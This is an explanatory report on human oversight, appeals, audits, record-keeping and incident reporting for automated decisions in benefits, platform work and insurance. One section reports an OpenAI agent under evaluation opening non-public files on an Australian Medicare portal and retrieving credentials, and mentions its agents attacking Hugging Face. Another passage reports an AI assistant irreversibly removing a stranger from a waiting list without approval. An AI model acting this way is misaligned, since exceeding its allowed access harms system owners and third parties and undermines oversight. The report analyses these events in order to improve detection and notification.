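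VBA had an early chance to correct the notices in April 2020, when one of its analysts reported that automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. Staff closed the report the same month without changing anything, because they thought the decision and the letter together satisfied the law. Later quality checks did not catch the problem because the checklist for automated decisions did not cover everything the law required in a notice.

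VBA disputes part of the criticism, maintaining that its automated decisions comply with all legal requirements and that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings. However, its staff acknowledged the errors VA OIG identified, and VBA promised to add dates and update the favourable findings in its letters by the end of October 2026. VA OIG's recommendation to bring the decisions and notices into line with the law was still open in August, according to its summary page.

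### Contesting the decision and living in the meantime

Once the woman in the example has reasons she can respond to, she needs someone who is obliged to consider her response. Article 22 of the GDPR directly gives people the right to human intervention and the right to contest a decision when the organisation relies on a contract or consent. Benefits offices more often rely on a law that authorises the decision, and that law must then provide the safeguards.

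An organisation normally has a month to respond to a request under Article 22, and can take two more if the request is complex, which is a long time to go without income. The woman can ask the office to restrict its use of the savings data while it checks whether the data is accurate, but the GDPR does not expressly require the office to resume her payments.

In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the constitutional right to due process entitles welfare recipients to a hearing before the government stops their payments. New York City had let recipients object in writing beforehand, but they could have a hearing in person only afterwards. The court required the earlier hearing because an eligible person who loses welfare may have nothing to live on during the dispute. It also considered written objections inadequate, partly because many recipients could not write well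 enough to argue their case.

The agency must give timely notice with detailed reasons, but the hearing does not have to be a full trial. The recipient must be able to speak, present evidence, question hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer. An impartial official must then decide based on the law and the evidence at the hearing, and state the reasons. In the example, the woman could ask how the office knew the account was hers. But she could bring the bank's evidence only if she knew about the account before the hearing.

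In his dissent, Justice Hugo Black warned that agencies would respond by investigating applicants for longer before granting benefits. Some people in need would then wait longer for their first payment. Continuing payments also costs public money when the agency turns out to be right, because it may be unable to recover what it paid in the meantime.

The court later limited this right in Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), when it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing, partly because those benefits did not depend on financial need. Courts now weigh the government's interest, including cost, against the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards. Evidence that an automated system often makes mistakes could strengthen the case for an earlier hearing. These decisions bind public authorities, so they do not help someone fired or refused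 a loan by a private company.

An agency can mishandle prior notice even where people have a right to it. VA OIG (2026) reported on how VA claims staff, rather than software, took adverse actions on veterans' benefits. It recommended standard due process notices and better tracking of actions that still lacked a final decision.

### What Uber called human review

A fresh decision helps only if the new reviewer can reach a different answer. In the Uber case before the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, the company had told all four drivers that it would not reactivate their accounts. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber told the court that software first looked for fraud using dozens of rules. It said two members of its operational risk team then made the final decision, under protocols that required them to examine other facts.

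In 2021, a lower court found that there was human intervention because two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the ruling. Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers, reports that the appeal court overturned this finding. Uber told the appeal court that its team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but gave too little evidence of what the employees had contributed.

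For three of the drivers, the court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted them or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the Uber appeal, the court also had no examples of the team talking to a blocked driver before making a final decision, and no figures on how often this happened. The court therefore treated these three deactivations as solely automated.

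The court decided differently about the fourth driver because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which the court thought made real human intervention sufficiently plausible. This does not mean Uber was right about the alleged fraud. The ruling also left him with less information than the other drivers, because the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. A company could therefore hold a short interview with each driver and then refuse to explain its software.

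The case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, was mainly about drivers' access to data such as their "fraud probability score" and earnings profile. In 2021 a lower court had already ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation. The appeal court went further. According to *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024), the processes it treated as automated decisions on the two platforms included calculating fraud scores, assigning rides and setting prices.

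In these cases, the companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and how much weight each carried at an aggregate level. Metikoš explains that the court wanted the drivers to have enough information to understand the reasons. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the Ola appeal, the information also had to be complete enough for them to challenge the decision. For example, a driver accused of fraud would need to know that cancelled trips had raised his fraud score before he could explain why he had cancelled them.

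Winning in court did not immediately get the drivers an explanation. In October 2023, the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had failed to comply with the ruling for two drivers and owed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. The drivers' union ADCU, which was involved in the dispute, reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that Uber had given more details only about its human review, and had not explained the profiling or the factors behind the decision.

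### Human review for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives people who work through apps stronger rights than the GDPR. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must also give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and provide a contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss it.

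The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must send a precise and reasoned reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if that is impossible, offer adequate compensation. These rights also cover decisions that a system supported but did not make. Under rules like these, the fourth Uber driver could have had both an interview and an explanation.

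The directive also requires platforms to provide enough staff to oversee their systems effectively, and bars them from dismissing or disciplining those staff for overriding an automated decision. However, it does not require a platform to keep paying a worker during the review, so a driver can still lose two weeks' income. The right to a review also excludes people who count as business users under separate EU rules for online intermediaries.

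Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. It will take time to establish how many have fully complied, because the European Commission has to check whether the laws that governments report meet the directive's requirements. A state may already have a platform law that covers only part of the directive. Spain, for example, has required companies since 2021 to tell workers' representatives about the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions. This helps a union understand a system but does not entitle a deactivated driver to a reasoned reply within two weeks.

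The delay matters because people generally cannot directly enforce a directive against a private company. A driver in a state that missed the deadline would have to rely on the GDPR and existing national law. James Farrar, ADCU's general secretary, warned in 2023 that the directive would be a "pointless paper tiger" unless governments enforced it.

### Correcting the data and paying for the harm

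If the benefits office restores the woman's payments but leaves the false match in its records, the system may stop them again. Article 16 of the GDPR gives her the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. Under Article 19, the office must normally pass the correction on to anyone who received the data from it. These rules are especially important for credit reference agencies, because a person who persuades one lender to ignore a mistake may otherwise face the same mistake with the next lender.

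A prediction is harder to correct than a factual error. The woman can prove that an account belongs to someone else, but a driver cannot easily prove that a 70% fraud score should have been 30%. He may have more success challenging the data behind the score, such as a trip he never made. To do that, he needs the company to explain which data it used.

To get compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR, a person must show that the organisation broke the regulation and that this caused them damage. The damage can be non-material, such as distress, and does not have to be serious, but the CJEU held in 2023 that a breach alone is not enough. The woman would need evidence of the false match and of the late fee it led to. If the office made a mistake without breaking data protection law, she would have to seek compensation under national law.

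The AI Act gives no general right to compensation. The Commission had proposed a separate AI liability directive to help injured people obtain evidence, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

A regulator can punish an organisation without compensating anyone. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated suspensions and deactivations, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator. The case began in 2020 with a complaint to CNIL on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority found that no human intervened when Uber temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, or temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low ratings.

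Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and says the fraud suspensions are usually brief, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*. Even if the fine stands, drivers who lost income need their own claims to recover it. A foundation has brought a collective action over different practices, alleging that Uber's automated pay-setting and ride allocation violate Article 22, according to Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*.

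### Why appeals leave most errors in place

Even if all these protections work, an appeal corrects only one person's case. If an organisation wrongly refused 10,000 people, 1% of them appealed and 90% of the appeals succeeded, it would correct 90 decisions and leave 9,910 wrongful refusals in place.

| What happens (invented figures) | Refusals corrected | Refusals still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% appeal and 90% of them succeed | 90 | 9,910 |
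| 1% appeal and all of them succeed | 100 | 9,900 |
| 10% appeal and 90% of them succeed | 900 | 9,100 |
| One appeal leads to a search that finds 80% of the wrongful refusals | 8,000 | 2,000 |

Better decisions on appeal could help at most ten more people here. Clearer notices and free advice might persuade more people to appeal, but even ten times as many appeals would leave over 9,000 errors uncorrected.

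Plaintiffs in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, a large American health insurer, allege a similar pattern. They sued in November 2023 over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long patients will need care after they leave hospital. They allege that UnitedHealth used it to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. According to their complaint, over 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed, and the company kept using the tool because it knew few people would appeal. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. In February 2025, the judge dismissed several claims but let others proceed, including one for breach of contract. The ruling did not decide whether the figures were correct.

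If the alleged rates were correct, 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,982 denials would stand, and nobody could tell from these figures how many of them were wrong. The plaintiffs treat the reversal rate as evidence that the tool is wrong over 90% of the time, but that does not follow, because patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. Even if only 2,000 of the denials were wrong, the reversal rate would be 90% if 18 wrongly denied patients won their appeals and two correctly denied patients lost theirs.

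People who are wrongly denied care may not appeal because they are ill, do not understand the letter or have already paid for the care themselves, so the low appeal rate does not show that the denials were sound either. Estimating the tool's error rate would require reviewing a random sample of all denials.

When an appeal succeeds, the organisation should find out why the decision was wrong and whether the same cause affected anyone else. This is especially useful with fixed rules, because a faulty rule produces the same error in similar cases. After the first successful appeal against a fraud finding based on wage averaging, Michigan's unemployment agency could have looked for other findings made the same way and found many wrongly accused people who had not appealed.

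Some reversals have no wider cause. A claimant may win because she found a document the office could not have known about. Reviewers should therefore record whether each reversal resulted from new evidence, a mistake in that case, faulty data or a faulty rule. If the cause was faulty data, the office in the opening example could search for other people it had matched by name and date of birth alone.

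Similar cases are harder to find when a learned model made the decisions, because no single rule connects them. The organisation could re-examine, for example, 100 refusals with similar inputs and scores. If it found 30 errors, it would have good reason to review the rest, but if it found one, it might reasonably stop. This search takes staff time and can reveal people who received too much. The organisation should decide beforehand whether it would demand that money back, because otherwise one claimant's successful appeal could leave other people in debt.

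The law does not always require an organisation that finds a wrong decision to search for other people harmed in the same way. When a platform finds that a decision violated a worker's rights, the Platform Work Directive requires it to take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing or abandoning the system. But the directive does not expressly require the platform to look for workers the system has already harmed in the same way. Those workers may still have to discover the error and appeal themselves, unless the organisation or a court starts a wider scheme to correct past decisions.

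## What must an organisation be ready to do when something goes wrong?

When a benefits office finds that it has wrongly stopped one claimant's payments, it has to work out who else the same fault has harmed and prevent it from harming more people. As part of its incident process, the office must detect the problem, decide who is in charge, stop or limit the AI system, switch to a fallback, preserve the evidence, find everyone affected, tell them and the authorities, correct the decisions, and change the system. Each step relies on something the office has to set up beforehand. Some of it, such as a copy of the data behind a decision, may be impossible to recreate later.

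### Detecting errors

Relying on complaints takes an organisation little work, because the people affected do the checking, but it means errors are found late. A person wrongly matched with someone else's savings account may need weeks to find out the reason for the decision and get proof from the bank, and in that time the system can make the same mistake with other people. Someone who receives too much money has less reason to complain, so that error may come to light only when the organisation asks for the money back.

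Complaints also give a distorted picture of where the errors are. Suppose the system wrongly stops payments to 100 people who have a welfare adviser and 100 who do not. If 20 of the people with an adviser complain and only two of those without one do, a manager who looked only at complaints would think the system made ten times as many mistakes about people with advisers.

An audit of randomly chosen decisions avoids this distortion. If a share *p* of all decisions is wrong, a randomly chosen decision is correct with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such decisions are all correct with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one error in *n* cases is therefore

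1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 2% of decisions are wrong, an audit of 149 cases has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If errors are rarer, the audit must be much larger to have the same chance.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Cases needed for a 95% chance of finding an error | Checking time at ten minutes per case |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 10 hours |
| 2% | 149 | 25 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
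| 0.1% | 2,995 | 499 hours |

An office that audited ten random cases a day would finish checking 149 cases in 15 working days. If it found no errors, it could be fairly confident that fewer than about 2% of decisions were wrong, but it could not rule out errors entirely.

The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor recognises only 60%, an error rate of 2% looks like 1.2%, and the office needs 249 cases for the same 95% chance. A fault that affects a small group is also easy to miss. Suppose the system gets half its decisions wrong for people with two surnames, who make up 1% of claimants, and makes no other mistakes. A random audit of all claimants would need 598 cases, but an audit of people with two surnames only five. The office should therefore take separate samples from groups it has reason to worry about.

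To run these audits, the office needs a complete list of decisions to draw from, including those no reviewer opened. It also needs auditors who did not make the original decisions and can see the original documents.

### Taking charge, stopping the system and keeping payments going

A caseworker who corrects one false match may treat it as a routine mistake. Written thresholds help staff recognise an incident. For example, staff might have to report any fault that could have affected more than one person, or any wrong decision that left someone without income. The office should also name an incident lead and a deputy whom staff can reach the same day. The lead should be able to stop the system without permission from the team that runs it, because that team may be reluctant to interrupt its own work.

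The lead may be able to stop only part of the system. In this case, the office could suspend decisions based on savings matches and leave the rest running, provided the developers built a separate switch for those decisions and staff have tested it. Stopping new matches does not recall letters already in the post or debts already with a collection agency, so the lead needs a list of the other systems and organisations that act on the output. If a vendor runs the system, the contract should state who can order a stop and how quickly the vendor must carry it out.

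Claimants still need their money while the system is off. The office in the earlier example has two reviewers and would need 28 to check every case by hand. A more realistic fallback is to keep paying people at the previous rate and check their savings later.

The office can estimate what this fallback would cost. Suppose the savings check would stop 200 people's payments in a month, 50 of them wrongly, and each person receives €800 a month. Paying all 200 for that month would cost €160,000. The 50 people entitled to the money would receive €40,000, and the 150 who were not would receive €120,000, which some of them might never repay. Managers should decide before an incident whether they would accept that cost, and check that they have the legal power to make the payments.

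### What a decision record has to contain

Before staff correct the matching rule, they should save the rule, the data it used and the logs, and suspend any automatic deletion of the relevant files. If they overwrite the rule first, they may lose the evidence of what it did.

A copy made during the incident shows only the situation at that point. If the office stopped the woman's payments in March and she disputes this in September, it needs to know what happened in March. That requires a decision record, the stored information that lets the office reconstruct one past decision. The table shows what the record of her case would contain and, for each field, the question the office could not answer without it.

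| Field | Her record (invented) | What the office could not answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood | Savings of €21,400 in an account matched by name and date of birth | Was the data wrong, or did the system misapply the rule? |
| Rule or model version | Matching rule 4, in use since 12 January | Which other decisions did the same rule affect? |
| Output | Recommendation to stop payment because savings exceed the limit | Did the idea come from the system or the reviewer? |
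| What the reviewer saw | Her total savings, but not the account holder's address | Could the reviewer have noticed the mistake? |
| Action | Approved without changes | Did the reviewer accept the recommendation or depart from it? |
| Reason | "Over the limit" | Did the reviewer consider whether the account was hers? |
| Time | Opened on 3 March at 16:52:10, approved at 16:52:50 | Did the review come before the payment stopped, and how long did it take? |

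The inputs are easy to lose because many databases keep only the current values. If the bank corrects its data in June, the woman's file may show no savings in September, and the March decision will seem to make no sense. So the office has to store the values it used or keep a history of every change.

A version of a fixed rule can be a few lines of text. For a learned model, the office needs the model itself, its settings, the score above which it flags a case, and the code that prepares the data. Getting these can be difficult if a vendor hosts the model and withdraws old versions. Some language models can also give different answers to the same input, so running the same version again might not reproduce the original output.

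Organisations may also forget to store what the reviewer saw. A case file can contain an account holder's address that never appeared on the reviewer's screen. Without a record of the screen, an investigator might blame the reviewer for missing a fact that the software did not show. The organisation does not need a screenshot of every case if it can rebuild the screen from the stored values and the version of the page layout.

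Reviewers should record their reasons when they decide, because a reason given months later may be a guess. Recorded times can also be used to check a later account, as they were when a witness said an examiner had made Michigan's fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk. The office should let staff add corrections to a record but not overwrite it, so that the times and reasons can be trusted. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, missing files later made it harder for parents to find out why the authorities had demanded money from them.

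### How long to keep the records

A complete decision record may contain bank details, health information and the reviewer's name. Keeping millions of these records increases the harm if somebody steals or misuses them. The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need for their purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. It sets no general time limit, so each organisation has to justify how long it keeps the data.

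The AI Act, by contrast, requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for a person with a complaint. If the woman had five years to sue and the office deleted its logs after six months, she could still sue for four and a half years after the office had lost the means to explain its decision.

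Organisations can reconcile the two by tying each retention period to a purpose. The office could keep the full record until the time for appeals and legal claims has passed, and then delete the bank details and documents. It might keep the claim number, rule version, output and date for longer so that it can find people affected by a fault discovered later. This shorter record is still personal data if the office can link the claim number to a person, so the office has to justify keeping it. Old versions of a rule contain no claimant data, so they can stay in a separate archive.

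During an appeal or an incident, the office can place a hold on the relevant records, which suspends their deletion. The GDPR allows an organisation to refuse an erasure request if it needs the data for legal claims. A person who needs the data for her own claim can also ask the organisation to keep it but restrict its use. The office must build the hold function in advance. It must also give each hold a review date, or records held temporarily may end up being stored permanently.

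Access controls reduce the risk in the meantime. The office can replace names with codes, keep the key elsewhere and log who opens a record. It could also store a digital fingerprint of a document instead of the document itself. This would let it check whether a copy someone produced later was genuine, but not recover a lost bank statement.

### Finding the people affected and correcting their decisions

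With these records, the office can search for every decision in which rule 4 matched an account by name and date of birth alone. It might find 1,200 cases among 40,000 and have staff check only those. Without a record of the version and inputs, staff would have to open all 40,000 files. DWP's search for carers it wrongly listed as overpaid covers nearly eight files for each person it expects to find.

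The search should include people who have since stopped receiving the benefit or repaid the supposed debt, because they may be owed money too. The office needs current contact details and a way to reach people who cannot read a standard letter. The letter should explain what went wrong and what the office will do. If the office already has the facts it needs, it can correct the decision without requiring an application.

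To correct decisions in bulk, an organisation needs somebody with the legal authority to reverse them and software that supports it. The office must also tell the debt collectors and other agencies that received the false information. Some actions cannot be undone. ASD (2026), a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and cyber security agency, relays a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval and could not reverse the change. Similarly, repaying benefits does not restore a home that somebody has lost. An organisation should identify irreversible actions before launch and require approval before the system takes them.

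Before restarting the savings check, the office should test the new rule on the false matches it found. Someone outside the team that wrote the rule should decide whether it is ready. A new random audit after the restart can show whether the correction has caused other errors.

### Logs and reporting deadlines in EU law

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, and these include the identity of the people who verified a match. A benefits system could therefore meet the logging requirement while omitting parts of the decision record described above, such as what the reviewer saw.

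Under Article 26(5), a deployer must stop using a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. This assumes the deployer has a fallback or can manage without the system. Serious incidents trigger further duties. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

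| Rule | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(5), risk | Deployer | Suspend use, and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay |
| AI Act, Article 26(5), serious incident | Deployer | Immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider | Report as soon as it establishes a link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of awareness at the latest |
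| GDPR, Article 33 | Organisation responsible for the personal data | Report a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible |

Article 73 shortens the reporting deadline to ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The time can start running when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a hospital that waits a week to tell the provider may use up much of the provider's time. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must then investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

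The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 and a reporting template in September 2025. Under the draft, indirect harm includes cases where a person acts on the system's mistake. If a system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on it to make a wrong diagnosis that harms the patient, the duty to report still applies. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so in practice reporting will start when the other high-risk duties do, in December 2027 or August 2028.

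The GDPR's 72-hour reporting rule already applies, but it covers breaches of security that lead to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. A wrong decision is not in itself such a breach, but sending the woman the other saver's bank statement would be. The office would have to report that breach unless it was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk was high, the office would also have to tell the saver without undue delay. The Commission has proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, but this is not yet law.

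The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* in 2025 to make reports from different countries comparable. The framework is voluntary and sets no legal deadline, but anyone who uses it must report on seven of its 29 criteria. The criteria include the harm, the people affected, the system and its task. The framework could help a regulator notice that similar systems have failed in several countries, but the office would still need its own decision records to explain what happened to one claimant.

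### The OpenAI agent on a Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website with statistics about the country's public health insurance. OpenAI was training and evaluating an unreleased model and had given the agent a research task on public spending on medicines. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident three months later. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), he said the site held non-sensitive information and that the government did not believe the agent had accessed personal data.

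The incident offers unusually detailed evidence about detection and notification, although it did not involve a decision about a person. In November, the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from them and dates the access to the early hours of 19 June in Australia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post relaying the Guardian's reporting, adds the date the agency contacted OpenAI.

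| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 18 June |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal | 89 |
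| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |

Neither OpenAI nor the agency noticed the access when it happened. OpenAI found it in a review of past training and evaluation, which it started after its agents attacked the technology company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI may also have taken a week to notice that attack, according to unnamed sources cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Albanese said that investigators would examine why the government's systems had failed to detect the access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

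Complaints were unlikely to reveal this incident because no member of the public had lost anything. A random audit would not have been much more likely to reveal it. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and if one run in a million involved unauthorised access, the company would need to check about three million random runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. For rare but serious events, an organisation needs automatic alerts for specific actions, such as an agent's attempt to open restricted files, and staff on duty who can stop the agent.

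OpenAI took at least 29 days after documenting the incident to tell the agency. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, but the incident did not come up. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it at the time. When OpenAI notified the agency, it wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public.

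The agency's staff checked that inbox once a day and found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. According to Information Age, the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its email, but the agency took 12 days to ask for details. OpenAI was responsible for choosing a poor channel, but the government also lacked a fast route from that inbox to the people who coordinate a national response.

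The extra weeks of investigation did not make the notice complete. OpenAI's email said it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the company's later statement listed credentials among the items the model had retrieved (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports that OpenAI also later added a state parks service to the list of affected agencies. An early notice with regular updates would have given the agency more time to protect its portal, even if some details had changed.

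OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, largely accepted this at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Kwon apologised, called the response "not good enough" and said the company had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. He also supported mandatory reporting of breaches. A week earlier, OpenAI had admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better.

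On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which does not commit it to introducing such reporting. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the government also plans a new AI safety regulator and expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties. The government had not said what the reporting deadline would be. The Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

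A notification deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. The GDPR's 72-hour rule would not cover an incident without personal data, but a similar rule for AI incidents would have required OpenAI to give notice by about 15 August, 26 days before it sent its email. The 55 days before that would have stayed the same, because such a deadline starts only when the company becomes aware of the incident. To shorten that period, a regulator would also have to require companies to monitor their agents closely enough to notice incidents sooner.

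## Why is it hard to add a human check to a running system?

A human check is easier to design into a system before launch than to add afterwards. Once a system is running, staff follow procedures that leave no time for the check, other software acts on the output within seconds, and people depend on the payments it controls. Two governments recently had to try adding a check to a running system. The UK tax authority dropped a check from a benefit fraud exercise in 2025 and restored a version of it within weeks. In 2022, Australia's parliament required officials to use their judgement before cancelling job seekers' payments, and the government does not expect this to be in place before 2027. Neither system used machine learning. The British exercise matched two sets of data, and the Australian system applied fixed rules.

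### An Australian law that never reached the software

Job seekers in Australia must meet "mutual obligations", such as applying for jobs and attending appointments, in return for income support. Since 2018, the Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised people who repeatedly fail to meet them. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy and the computer system. Services Australia decides on the heavier penalties. Contracted companies, called employment service providers, set tasks for most job seekers and record the ones they miss.

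A job seeker who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits, they enter the "Penalty Zone" if Services Australia finds them capable of meeting their obligations. The first failure there costs them a week's payment, and the second costs two weeks'. The third ends the payment, and they must wait four weeks and apply again.

Under the original law, an official had to cancel the payment if they found no reasonable excuse for the third failure. The official therefore decided only whether there was a reasonable excuse. If there was none, they recorded the failure and the system cancelled the payment automatically.

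From 8 April 2022, an amendment changed the rule that officials "must" cancel a payment to "may", and required them to consider whether cancellation was the right response in the person's circumstances. The government's explanatory notes gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. But neither agency changed its software or procedures, so recording a failure still cancelled the payment without anyone considering the person's circumstances. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) concluded that these cancellations were unlawful.

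The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports 985 cancellations of this type, affecting 964 people, before DEWR paused them on 4 July 2024. The figure of 9,642 that has appeared in the press seems to be a copying error, because the Ombudsman's first report prints "964" with the footnote mark "2" directly after it.

An official took part in every one of these decisions and could prevent a cancellation by looking into the job seeker's excuse and accepting it. But the officials were answering the question set by the old law. An auditor who checked only whether a person was involved, or how often officials disagreed with a proposed penalty, would have found nothing wrong.

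The missing question mattered most for people in difficult circumstances. Of those affected, 24% had at least one recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but only 16% of the people using the employment service. These figures suggest that many files contained something for an official to weigh, but they do not show how many people would have kept their payments if an official had used the discretion.

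### Why nobody noticed for 17 months

The mistake began when officials drafted the amendment. DEWR's policy staff believed the new wording would only give existing practice a better legal basis, and they assumed the department's lawyers knew how the automated process worked. The lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording required, and did not consider how it would affect automated cancellations.

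Services Australia came close to finding the problem. In April 2021, its staff asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and called a discussion "critically important". The two agencies met four days later. Afterwards, DEWR wrote that the bill was not meant to change any process and that it understood Services Australia had identified no impacts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no record of how Services Australia had reached that view, or that it had asked any further questions.

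Later quality checks could not easily catch the error either. DEWR tested whether new versions of the software followed its business rules, the written instructions for what the software should do. Nobody had changed those rules, so software that broke the law could still pass the test. Services Australia did check whether decisions had support in legislation, but its staff already believed the automated step was lawful.

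The job seekers were also unlikely to report the problem. Someone who lost a payment after missing an appointment would have assumed this was the penalty they had been warned about. To recognise the problem, they would have needed to know that one word of the law had changed.

External lawyers spotted the problem in September 2023, while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. If the 985 cancellations were spread evenly over the period, about 350 happened after the lawyers' warning.

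DEWR could argue that it needed to be sure of the law before it stopped applying a penalty that Parliament had created. The Ombudsman accepted this only in part. He left open whether DEWR should have acted in September 2023, but held that the draft advice gave it enough reason to act without delay. By waiting, DEWR left job seekers at risk of losing payments unlawfully if the advice was right. A pause would have meant paying some people whose payments might have been cancelled anyway, while each unlawful cancellation could leave someone without money for food or rent.

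### What the pause left running

The July 2024 pause covered only one section of the law. Another section allowed cancellation when someone whose payment was already suspended failed to get back in touch within four weeks. The system wrongly cancelled the payments of 45 more people under that section before DEWR paused those cancellations too, on 24 September 2024.

DEWR applied the July pause manually instead of reprogramming the system, and it was still doing so in late 2025. Other parts of the process carried on as before. In February 2025, Services Australia was still sending letters warning people that their next failure could lead to cancellation, although it would not.

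Repairing the software can cause new errors. DEWR fixed two errors that had kept people in the Penalty Zone for too long, then discovered in February 2024 that the fixes had caused another, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people. A review by the consulting firm Deloitte, completed in June 2025, found that the system had become increasingly unstable and could not provide any assurance about its decisions. A department in this position cannot simply add a screen with a second question for the official, because it does not know what else the change will affect.

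As a more general safeguard, the 2022 law also required the head of DEWR to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of legally binding rules on natural justice, human rights, transparency, bias, privacy and accessibility in digital employment services. Parliament imposed this duty more than a year before a royal commission reported on Robodebt, an earlier Australian scheme that raised welfare debts automatically. DEWR consulted on a draft in 2022 and 2023. After the commission's report, it postponed the work so the rules would match a planned government-wide approach to automated decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman replied that DEWR could have issued the rules and revised them later.

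DEWR published a new draft in 2026 and took comments until 28 September. At the end of October it was still considering them, so the framework did not yet exist four and a half years after the law required it.

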